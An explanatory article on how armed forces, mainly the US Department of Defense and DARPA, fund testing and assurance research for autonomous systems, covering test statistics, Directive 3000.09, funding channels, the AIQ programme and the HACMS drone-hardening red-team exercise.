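# Military sponsorship of AI testing and assurance research for autonomous systems

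## What testing and assurance mean, and why learned behaviour makes them hard

Armed forces pay universities, companies and their own laboratories to work out how to test autonomous systems and show that they are safe enough to use. An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one, such as a drone that flies a supply route, a vehicle that drives itself across country, or a missile battery that picks out incoming rockets. The largest visible sponsor is the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon and, in official documents since September 2025, often the Department of War. Engineers have good ways to build confidence in software that people write line by line, but much weaker ways when the software's behaviour comes from training on data, and the research addresses this gap.

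### Four terms and one drone

Suppose a small cargo drone has to find its own landing place. A camera under its body photographs the ground several times a second. A neural network, trained on thousands of pictures of landing pads, uses each photograph to estimate where the pad is. Ordinary flight software, written by hand, steers to that spot, descends and stops the motors. The specification might require that, by day and in winds below ten metres a second, the drone land within one metre of the pad's centre, never stop its motors more than twenty centimetres above the ground, and climb away if a person is standing on the pad.

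Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a drone under chosen conditions and judging the results against its intended job. For example, a crew might fly 200 landings and measure how far each one ends from the centre of the landing area. The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults while they are still building the system, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops use it in conditions close to combat. An independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges the results of operational tests on the larger programmes.

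Verification checks that the drone meets its specification. Flight tests are part of this, but an engineer can also read the few lines of code that stop the motors and confirm that that code never runs when the drone is above twenty centimetres.

Validation checks that the drone serves its purpose in real use. Suppose it meets every line of the specification and then goes to a unit whose landing pads are under snow for four months of the year. The drone has passed verification but fails validation, because the specification left out snow.

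Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The evidence includes the 200 landings, the engineer's reading of the motor code, a rule that keeps the drone away from crowds, and perhaps a backup that makes it climb when the camera fails. This evidence amounts to assurance only if someone explains why it supports a particular claim, such as that the drone will not come down on a person, in a form that a sceptical colleague can challenge. Engineers call the written version of this argument a safety case. The argument is needed even when the test results are perfect, because a commander wants to know how the drone will behave on future landings.

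### How engineers assured software before machine learning

Builders of flight controls and railway signals have never relied on testing alone. They begin with requirements for the whole machine and divide them into requirements for each part, then for each piece of software, until each is small enough for a programmer to implement in a few lines of code. They record the links between these levels, which makes the design traceable. An auditor can start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or start from a requirement and find its code and tests. The builders must remove or explain any code that serves no requirement.

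Coverage testing then measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. DO-178C, the standard that civil aviation authorities accept for airborne software, requires stricter coverage when the consequences of failure are worse. Where a failure could bring down an aircraft, the tests must run every line and also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The drone's software might stop the motors only if the height is below twenty centimetres, the pad is in view and nothing is in the way. Those three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough, one with every condition true and three with exactly one false.

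This confidence comes from a chain of reasoning, in which the number of test flights plays a fairly small part. People wrote down what they wanted, they can point to the code that does it, and they have tested that code in every way that matters to its logic. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, similarly describes the tradition as design under rigorous safety standards followed by system tests that demonstrate compliance. It adds that these standards are limited because they were developed for systems with a human in the loop and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service.

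### What learning breaks

The drone's neural network is what DARPA calls a learning-enabled component, one whose behaviour rests on knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process. The traditional procedure runs into trouble at its first step with such a component, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel brightness, what a landing pad looks like from every height and angle and in every light. That is why the drone needs a neural network. The training pictures stand in for the missing specification, but they are only examples and don't define what should happen in cases they leave out. The drone as a whole still has the requirement "Find the pad", but a verifier has no detailed requirement to check the network against.

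Traceability also fails. The network consists of perhaps millions of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, so an auditor who picks one of them will not find a requirement that it serves. Coverage testing fails because complete coverage becomes too easy to achieve. The code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single photograph will exercise practically all of it. The tester can then report complete coverage of the code while having learned almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which is encoded in the weights.

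The surroundings are also open-ended. Even a tiny greyscale image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, has about 10 to the power of 24,082 possible versions. Conventional programs have large input spaces too, but their structure lets an engineer sort inputs into groups that the code treats alike, so that one test can represent a whole group. For example, any height above twenty centimetres leads down the same branch. Testers have no such reliable grouping for a neural network. It may give different answers for two photographs that look identical to a person, and someone who wants the drone to crash can search for such pairs. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working under this kind of deliberate manipulation. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a network's answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one, which is a form of formal verification, but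 this does not establish which images the drone will meet.

Finally, the behaviour changes with each update. Most networks in service do not learn while they operate, so engineers collect the pictures that caused trouble, retrain the network, and release a new version. Retraining to fix landings at dusk may shift any of the weights, including those needed for landings at noon. When hand-written software has a traceable design, engineers can identify which parts a change can affect and leave the rest alone, but they have no comparable way to identify what retraining can affect.

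A neural network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time, but there is no way to tell from its design what it will do with a new picture. DARPA's description of widely used machine learning as "inherently unpredictable" is therefore a little too strong, but the problem is still serious for anyone who has to sign a safety case. DARPA proposes continual assurance, in which engineers provisionally establish at design time that a system is safe and functions correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgement in operation as the system and its environment change. This includes run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor hands control to a trusted backup before the system crosses a safety limit. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes an early trial of this idea, in which monitors on a taxiing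 aircraft detected an obscured camera feed and stopped the aircraft.

### The arithmetic of testing alone

It is reasonable, up to a point, to treat the network as a sealed box and fly the drone until everyone is satisfied that it works, without considering requirements or traceability. A short calculation shows the limits of this approach.

Suppose each landing fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successful landings in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor drone can therefore pass a test by luck, and the tester wants to keep that chance small. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, she needs a drone with failure rate p to have no more than a 1 − C chance of getting through. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

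n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

which is the number of landings she must observe without a single failure. At 95% confidence it comes to roughly 3 divided by p. The last column below assumes that one drone flies around the clock and takes five minutes over each landing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Landings without failure, at 95% confidence | Flying time for one drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about a day |
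| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 3½ months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 28 years |

The crew's 200 perfect landings thus show, at 95% confidence, only that the drone fails in less than about 1.5% of landings. Whether a failure rate of one in a thousand would be good enough depends on use. At that rate, a fleet that makes 500 landings a day would average a failure every other day; at one in a million, it would average more than five years between failures. Engineers often want far lower rates for the worst outcomes. In civil aviation, the customary figure for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years of flying. The older tradition relies on requirements and design because so much testing is impossible.

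The formula can also understate how much testing is needed, because it assumes no failures. If the drone fails one landing, the number of landings required to meet the one-in-a-thousand target rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a drone with a true failure rate of one in ten thousand, ten times better than the target, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 landings.

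The assumption that the landings are independent and resemble those in service is a more serious problem. Three thousand descents to the same pad on the same sunny afternoons are closer to one trial repeated many times than to three thousand separate trials. A computer could run three million virtual landings in a short time, but the resulting figure would apply to a simulated camera over simulated ground. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert (2026) write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that digital twins, which are detailed software models of real systems, can give over-optimistic results unless test agencies check them against reality, and that they cannot yet fully replace live trials. Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin have both headed DOT&E.

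A failure rate applies to a stable range of conditions, but in war an enemy can change the conditions on purpose, for example by painting false landing pads. The rate from last month's tests is then weak evidence about next month, however many trials were run. A red team, a group that attacks the system on its owner's behalf, can discover that false pads work but not how often the enemy will use them.

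The 2,995 landings are evidence only about the version of the software that flew them. Once engineers retrain the network, the new version strictly has zero landings. It is well worth rerunning stored photographs from earlier flights to confirm that the new version still handles them. But to apply the old failure rate to the new version, engineers must assume that both versions also behave alike on pictures nobody has stored, which is in doubt. With weekly updates, our single drone would never complete even the ten-day test. The Pentagon is moving towards such frequent updates. Schmidt and colleagues cite the Navy's update of its Aegis ship-combat software at sea in 2024, and argue that a testing system suited to static hardware is struggling to handle continuous change.

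Testing alone can support modest claims about a fixed system in familiar conditions. Stronger claims need some other reason to believe the system will perform well in untested cases, and most research in this field is a search for such reasons.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and that the department most recently updated it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms such as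 the cargo drone, but it would cover the drone if it were fitted with a warhead and the same camera system were retrained to find vehicles.

Such weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that they will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, and that they are robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. The directive gives no figures for any of this, so it provides no values for p or C in the formula above. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of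 risk and reliability.

The text is more specific about updates. After initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools wherever feasible. New operating states need additional tests, and a change in how the system can move between states may call for a new operational test of the whole system. These last two provisions suit hand-written software better than learned behaviour. A drone may have the states "search", "descend", "land" and "climb away" both before and after retraining, with the same permitted moves between them, but recognise different things as a landing pad. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the specific trigger for a full retest might not. The Department of Defense also requires proof that autonomy algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new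 data. This is sensible against an enemy who adapts, but it means a steady flow of new versions with little flight testing.

Besides testing, many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships with people aboard against sudden attack. The deputy secretary may also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, which are in a separate section, so the duty to test would remain. But a waiver would remove a check on that testing, because senior officials use the review to confirm that it was adequate. The 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24, but the advocates and experts who spoke to the trade publication Breaking Defense saw no major new limits on development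 in it.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that this gives the policy a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, two aims that are in tension. It uses "assurance" more broadly than engineers do, to include contract terms that stop a supplier from disabling a system on which troops depend. It also distinguishes reliability, which is performance without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which extends to conditions outside those the designers intended. Counting successful trials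 is much less useful for assessing robustness than for assessing reliability.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning of friendly fire and civilian deaths and asking how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department met its deadline of 3 September 2026. No new text appears to have become public by early December, and the January 2023 version remains the best available guide to what the Pentagon requires.

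People who accept everything above still disagree about how military money affects this research. Some think defence pays for assurance work that nobody else will fund, while others think it steers research towards war. A third group wants to defend established safety engineering against weaker commercial evaluations, and a fourth thinks speed should take priority over testing. Much of the disagreement is about values, but it also involves four questions of fact: whether these methods would exist without defence money, whether the sponsor's problem changes which methods researchers build, whether defence sets the priorities of civilian research, and whether methods that began in defence suit civilian standards.

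## How defence money reaches testing research

A defence ministry that wants better tests for autonomous systems can fund a professor, announce a competition, use its own laboratory, or write a requirement into a contract and leave the supplier to work out how to meet it. These routes give the ministry different amounts of control over the research. The American versions are by far the best documented.

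### The channels

The president's 2027 budget requests $5.039 billion for DARPA, where a programme usually starts with one person. Office leaders and programme managers plan and run the research. A manager chooses the question, and the researchers who win funding mostly choose how to answer it. Many programme managers are academics on leave for a few years. Patrick Shafto, for example, is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University who joined the agency in September 2023, according to his speaker's biography for *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. DARPA announced his programme on mathematical guarantees for AI eight months after he joined.

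A defence agency publishes its research question in a solicitation, a public call that states the problem, the measures of progress and the rules for bidding. DARPA's calls, including the one for DICE, a programme on groups of cooperating AI agents, often exclude research that mainly yields "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". This makes sense for an agency that exists to take risks, but it excludes much of what safety engineers do, which is to improve an accepted procedure a little each time something goes wrong. Broader calls leave more room for researchers' own ideas. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* invites proposals under a few wide themes, one of which includes "assured" AI.

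Fellowships and early-career grants are looser still, because the sponsor picks a person and a field and then has little say over the results. They also make influence hard to trace. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges money from Shafto's programme, the Navy, an Army early-career award and a Pentagon scheme for university teams, as well as from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Meta. The list doesn't show which sponsor made the paper possible.

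Military and civilian sponsors share the choice of research questions in joint programmes. One example is AI Forge, which DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes as a joint effort with NSF in collaboration with CAISI, the civilian centre for AI standards.

The armed services also have their own laboratories, including the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory. As both sponsor and employer, a service can keep a team on one problem for decades, give it classified data and decide what it may publish. Laboratory staff often manage outside research contracts too, so their view of what counts as a good result influences work at universities that have never worked with them directly.

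A test range gives the military control over access. Few universities can fly an experimental aircraft under neural-network control, with a safety pilot aboard and the airspace cleared, as DARPA and the Air Force did with a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The range's owner decides which systems fly, what the instruments record and who sees the data. Shared software has a similar but weaker effect. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* lists several toolkits that the American contractor develops for testers across the Pentagon, including one that checks how neural networks perform in unfamiliar conditions. Once a tester has installed such a tool, the properties it measures are the easiest to report.

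Contract requirements reach companies that would never answer a research call. If the Pentagon refuses to accept a system without certain evidence, the supplier has to produce that evidence and will try to recover the cost in its price. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), written by a Navy officer with funding from a defence research programme, describes the present rules. A 2024 manual from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. It also introduces Data Cards, which document datasets. Courtney wants a binding instruction making these and the equivalent Model Cards compulsory deliverables in every AI contract.

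The demand is weaker than it looks because the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide how much evidence is enough. They set their own sample sizes, accept different statistical methods and require different adversarial tests. Courtney gives the hypothetical example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's assurance case. A researcher who develops a new kind of evidence therefore has to persuade each service separately. Congress has ordered a common assessment framework, due by June 2027.

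Courtney also points out that neither the manual nor the 2026 defence authorisation act makes red-team attacks a formal stage of model testing. Contracts therefore create steadier demand for measuring ordinary performance than for measuring adversarial robustness. Enforcement also depends on staff. The Pentagon's chief AI office oversees the department's rules on responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the office faces workforce and collaboration problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026.

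Military laboratories and contractors pay for some of their engineers to sit on the committees of civilian standards bodies, such as SAE International and ASTM International. Drafting a standard takes months, and members whose employers do not cover that time must work unpaid, so sponsored engineers can more easily write the text that a committee considers. The sponsors have no veto, because manufacturers and regulators also sit on the committees.

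### The budget categories

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money into eight numbered categories, which run roughly from theory to equipment already in use. The right-hand column below shows where work on the cargo drone from the previous section might fall.

| Category | What it pays for | Testing work on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Understanding, with no particular product in mind | Proving how far a network's answer can shift when the picture changes |
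| 2. Applied research | Work towards a recognised military need | Turning the proof into software that can analyse a landing-pad network |
| 3. Advanced technology development | Building and trying out components | Flying a safety monitor on an experimental drone |
| 4. Component development and prototypes | Trying a prototype in realistic conditions | Landing trials in wind and snow |
| 5. System development and demonstration | Engineering a product for production | The formal tests before a decision to buy |
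| 6. Management support | Test ranges, facilities and general support | Cameras and radar at the range |
| 7. Operational systems development | Upgrading systems already in service | Retesting after the network is retrained |
| 8. Software pilot programmes | Software that one budget line funds from development through to use | Continuous testing of each new release |

The first three budget categories fund most research on new test methods, and the sixth funds some through its money for test ranges. From the fourth category onwards, most testing applies existing methods to a particular machine, and the funders have a delivery date to meet. A new method therefore needs a different funder before it can enter use. DARPA may pay to develop a monitor and try it on an experimental aircraft, but a programme office whose drone is already late and expensive has to decide whether to adopt it.

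None of the eight categories is for assurance. The Pentagon lists its research programmes every year in the R-1, most recently the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), but work on testing is included in much larger budget lines. In the budget request for 2020, DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) put $220.8 million of basic research under mathematics and computer science, and that total does not show how much concerned testing.

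Budget lines also change and can cover several fields, so any single figure for American military spending on AI assurance is an estimate. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a commercial summary of budget documents, describes a new DARPA basic research line of $360.5 million in the 2026 request, which absorbs older ones. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists zero in the same request for an applied research line covering computing and communications, though the work may have been moved rather than stopped. For the third category, HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* gives a request of $345.6 million, spread over AI, electronics, quantum science and several other fields.

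### AIQ, from call to result

Shafto's programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), is a useful example because DARPA published its terms in detail and some of the researchers have begun to publish results. It concerns generative AI (models that produce text or images) rather than drones, but it addresses the problem that the 2,995 test landings left unsolved, which is how to draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones.

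In DARPA's announcement of 29 May, *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), Shafto complained that evaluators quiz AI systems as they would a person, although rewording a question may change a model's answer. The solicitation followed on 4 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA hypothesises that mathematical methods, together with better measurement and modelling, will allow "guaranteed quantification of AI capabilities".

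DARPA divided the problem into three levels. At the first, specific problems, a team sees how a model performs on some questions and predicts how it will perform on similar ones. At the second, classes of problems, the team predicts performance across an ability, such as logical reasoning, and works out how abilities combine. At the third, natural classes, the team starts with a class of problems and identifies which model will handle it best, if possible from the model's architecture before anyone trains it.

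One of the tools that DARPA suggests for the first level is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Let f(x) be the probability that a model answers question x correctly, and let d(x, y) be some measure of the distance between two questions. If a mathematician can prove that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

for every pair of questions, then a test at x also tells her something about y. Suppose that testing puts f(x) at 0.90, that L is 2, and that a rewording lies at a distance of 0.03. The model must then answer the rewording correctly with a probability of at least 0.84, even if nobody has ever tried it. The difficulty is to prove a small enough L for a real network, under a measure of distance that puts questions with the same meaning close together. If the best provable L were 50, the same sum would allow any probability from 0 to 1, and the guarantee would be true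 but useless.

In DARPA's AIQ programme, teams in the first technical area derive mathematical guarantees, and a team in the second tests them at scale. No organisation may work in both areas, so none tests its own guarantees. Kitware won a $3.7 million contract for the testing role, which it described in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Its toolkit, MAGNET, records each theoretical claim and its assumptions on an "evaluation card", then runs experiments to see whether the claim holds. According to the abstract of *MAGNET*, AIQ evaluates theories about a model rather than scoring the model itself, as an ordinary benchmark does.

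The role of NIST, the civilian standards agency, is unclear. On the programme's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA says it will "work closely with partners" at NIST and in the Pentagon. The solicitation mentions only a government evaluation team that helps to develop the tests and document best practice, without naming its members. These documents do not show that NIST had any influence over the metrics.

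### What the call settled in advance

DARPA let bidders use any mathematics, but it was much less flexible about how it would judge the results, which it decided before selecting any teams.

For specific problems, a prediction should fall within 5% of the test value. For classes of problems, the team is judged on whether it correctly predicts the model's responses, and on their brevity. For natural classes, the team must pick the best model. Where possible, the questions come from existing benchmarks. The evaluators use open models, including Llama and at least one of phi-2, ViT, Llava, Kosmos-2 and Stable Diffusion. They then "close" these models by training them further, apparently so that the theory teams face versions they have not seen.

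Much of this is sensible, because common questions and models make rival theories comparable, and hidden versions make it harder to tune a theory to the test. DARPA has done something similar before. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it responded in the late 1980s to years of extravagant promises from AI researchers by adopting the Common Task Framework, in which everybody works on the same concrete problem with public data, and an evaluator scores the results on data the builders have not seen. Machine learning still largely relies on this arrangement, so a sponsor's decision about scoring can remain in use long after the original programme has ended.

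But the 5% target measures how accurately a team predicts performance, not how safe the system is. Suppose a team predicts that the cargo drone will land successfully every time, and it succeeds in 96 landings out of 100. The prediction is within 5%, but the drone fails forty times as often as the one-in-a-thousand target allows. A team could therefore meet the 5% target without learning anything about rare failures or their consequences. DARPA wrote the metric for models answering benchmark questions, where a forecast that close would be useful. Yet in the solicitation it justifies the programme by the need to minimise the probability and consequences of failure in autonomous and semi-autonomous technologies, and cites Directive 3000.09.

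The selection process reinforced these choices. Bidders had three weeks from publication to submit a two-page abstract, which favours groups that already have a suitable idea. Under the amended version of *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA invites full proposals only from bidders whose abstracts it finds "selectable". It then assesses each proposal on its own merits, first for scientific quality, next for its contribution to the agency's national security mission, and last for realistic costs. A researcher who thought average accuracy was the wrong thing to predict could have argued so in an abstract, but the call also required bidders to explain how they would meet the programme's metrics.

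DARPA expected AIQ research to be unclassified, anticipated no restrictions on publishing fundamental research, and pressed for open-source software. These terms are a large concession to how universities work, and they allow civilian evaluators to use whatever AIQ produces.

### Results so far

The programme has two eighteen-month phases. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start in January 2025, but SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of an official notice, records an award of $1,768,725 to the research institute SRI International on 15 May. If the first phase began about then, it ended around November 2026, and its closing evaluation has either just taken place or is about to. DARPA had published no programme-wide results by early December.

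Shafto gave a keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, at the ICML workshop in July 2026. The abstract still describes a field with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". It mentions promising avenues but gives no figures. Conference organisers chose the workshop as one of 44 from 247 proposals, and it accepted more than 100 papers, according to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026). Several of the workshop's organisers work on AIQ. Kitware has an interest in making the programme look lively, but the paper count suggests that people whom DARPA does not pay are now working on its question.

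Individual teams have published more, some of it theory. For example, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) is an AIQ-supported Harvard paper on how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Two later papers are easier to compare with DARPA's aims.

Faghih and colleagues tested Shafto's complaint about rewording. They took questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, had a language model paraphrase them, and discarded any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98% of cases. The researchers then gave every version to 13 models, with random variation in the answers switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. But on up to 23% of individual questions,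 a model's usual answer to the paraphrases was right while its answer to the original was wrong, or the reverse. The models were old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026, with GPT-4.1 the newest from OpenAI, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

This supports the premise of AIQ but exposes a weakness in its simplest metric. If "test value" means a model's average score, predicting that rewording changes nothing would often be accurate to within five points, yet it would miss every flipped answer. The metric for classes of problems is better here because it scores predictions of the responses themselves.

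van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, come closest to the kind of prediction that DARPA asked for. One of the nine authors, all at Stanford University, had AIQ funding. Developers would like to forecast how a large model will score on a benchmark by testing small, cheap ones, but on a hard benchmark the small models all score about zero, which leaves no trend to extend. The Stanford group makes the benchmark easier by degrees. In one version, the researchers show the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, and so on. Even weak models begin to score, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint. The researchers fit one curve to model size and hint level together:

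accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the hint level, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models too weak to score, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S. The researchers fit the curve to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero to predict a large model's score without hints.

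Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the standard method. In the most detailed case, which used a stronger model's predictions as the hint, the group fitted the curve to models with at most a thousandth of the large model's training computation. The large model scored 25.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, within 3 points of the forecast. This would meet DARPA's criterion of "within 5% of the test value" if the agency means percentage points, but could fail if it means 5% of the score, which allows an error of only 1.3 points.

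The method is a real advance, but it forecasts from a fitted curve and comes with no proof. Half its errors exceed 4.3 points, and there is no proven limit on the largest. It also predicts scores on the same benchmark, which doesn't show how the model would behave in use. After about eighteen months, AIQ money has helped produce better predictions and clearer evidence of the problem, but there is no public sign yet of a useful guarantee for a full-scale model.

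### Other countries

Britain relies more heavily on a government laboratory. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the Ministry of Defence, does some research itself and funds much of the rest at universities and companies, so the people who commission a study usually have the expertise to judge it. The ministry's rules for AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. They cover the whole life of a system and make senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for compliance. Like the Pentagon's test manual, they create demand for assurance methods, but a single set of rules covers all the services. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a new body for defence research and evaluation, alongside a separate one, UK Defence Innovation, with a ring-fenced £400 million a year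 for bringing in commercial technology. It is too early to tell whether this split will help or harm assurance research.

From 2018, Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre in Brisbane brought together companies, universities and defence scientists, with a federal commitment of up to A$50 million over seven years. Its remit included the rules and evidence that operators need before a regulator will approve the use of an autonomous machine, and this work produced a code of practice for autonomous vessels. Few military sponsors fund such work directly. In 2023 the government replaced the fund behind the centre with a new agency, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, and the original seven years are now over. It is unclear whether the centre still receives defence research money, which is a problem because its methods need continued maintenance.

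The European Commission runs the European Defence Fund, which has between seven and eight billion euros for 2021 to 2027, about a third of it for research and the rest for development. Consortia from several member states compete for topics that the Commission sets each year after consulting governments. The fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people, except for early warning and defensive countermeasures. Directive 3000.09 has no such restriction. A European team can therefore win money to test an autonomous vehicle or a drone defence system, but not to assure a weapon that the rule excludes. In July 2025 the Commission proposed folding the fund into a wider competitiveness fund from 2028.

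The European Defence Agency is a separate body through which governments choose joint projects and pay for those they join. It has less money of its own and relies more on getting ministries to agree on terms, as in its 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. NATO is in a similar position. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, drawing on test centres affiliated with its technology accelerator, DIANA. Member states own most of those centres and pay for most of the research, so NATO influences the work mainly through common standards and by introducing start-ups to testers.

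Much less information is public about China. The armed forces publish some procurement notices, and universities with military ties publish papers on testing autonomous systems. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government urged states to improve safety assessment of military AI and to keep weapons under human control. But China publishes nothing as detailed as the R-1, and no public solicitation comparable to AIQ's shows what a Chinese sponsor counts as a good test. China may well fund a great deal of this work, but the public evidence is too thin to establish how much, or whether its sponsors ask for different things.

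## The case that defence pays for assurance nobody else will fund

Supporters of military sponsorship argue that companies buy too little strong assurance because it is expensive and much of the benefit goes to others. They say armed forces are willing to pay for it because enemies look for faults in their machines, which can kill people when they fail. Armed forces also publish many of the results, so a pacemaker manufacturer can use methods that a defence ministry paid for.

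seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which every other program on the machine has to trust. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that its builders spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and nine more on proof tools. Suppose a person-year costs $250,000, making the bill $5.5 million, and 40 manufacturers would each save $500,000 by having such a kernel. Together they would save $20 million, but a manufacturer that paid the whole bill would not recover its money, so each does best by waiting for another to pay.

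Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards all managed the DARPA programme that their paper describes. They put more weight on the obstacles that proofs delay a product, few people know how to write them, and society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws. They say little about competitors who wait. Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries, such as web entertainment, unless regulators, courts or insurers demand them.

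In its description of Assured Autonomy, a programme on learning-enabled components, DARPA says that military missions depend on safe and correct operation, so their software needs "predictable behavior and strong assurance". The resulting tools are to be "made widely available for use in commercial and defense sectors", and the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* repeats this promise. Fisher and colleagues also hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which military contracts require proofs, contractors learn to produce them, and the same companies then apply the skill to insulin pumps and pacemakers.

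### A helicopter under attack

The best evidence for this view is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its air team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The team's project was worth US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

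DARPA first gave a red team six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documents and their source code. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, but the red team also got into its computers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

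The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, many of them in a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the software was memory safe, which means that it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Many attacks work by making a program do this. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching it would eventually take effect at the motor controller. The proof about valid messages was needed because a drone that discarded every message would also discard all the invalid ones. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and found no way to break in by radio.

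The second phase allowed for unverified software, because engineers can rarely replace all the software on a real aircraft. The team installed seL4 on the mission computer, which talks to the ground and directs the flight, and divided the computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held an ordinary copy of Linux with unverified camera software. Mathematicians had already proved that seL4, when suitably configured, stops a program in one partition from reading or changing anything in another except through channels that the designers allow.

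DARPA then gave the attackers root access (full administrator control) inside the camera partition, as if they had already broken into it. In six weeks they wrecked the camera software but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight, even when they attacked the quadcopter in the air.

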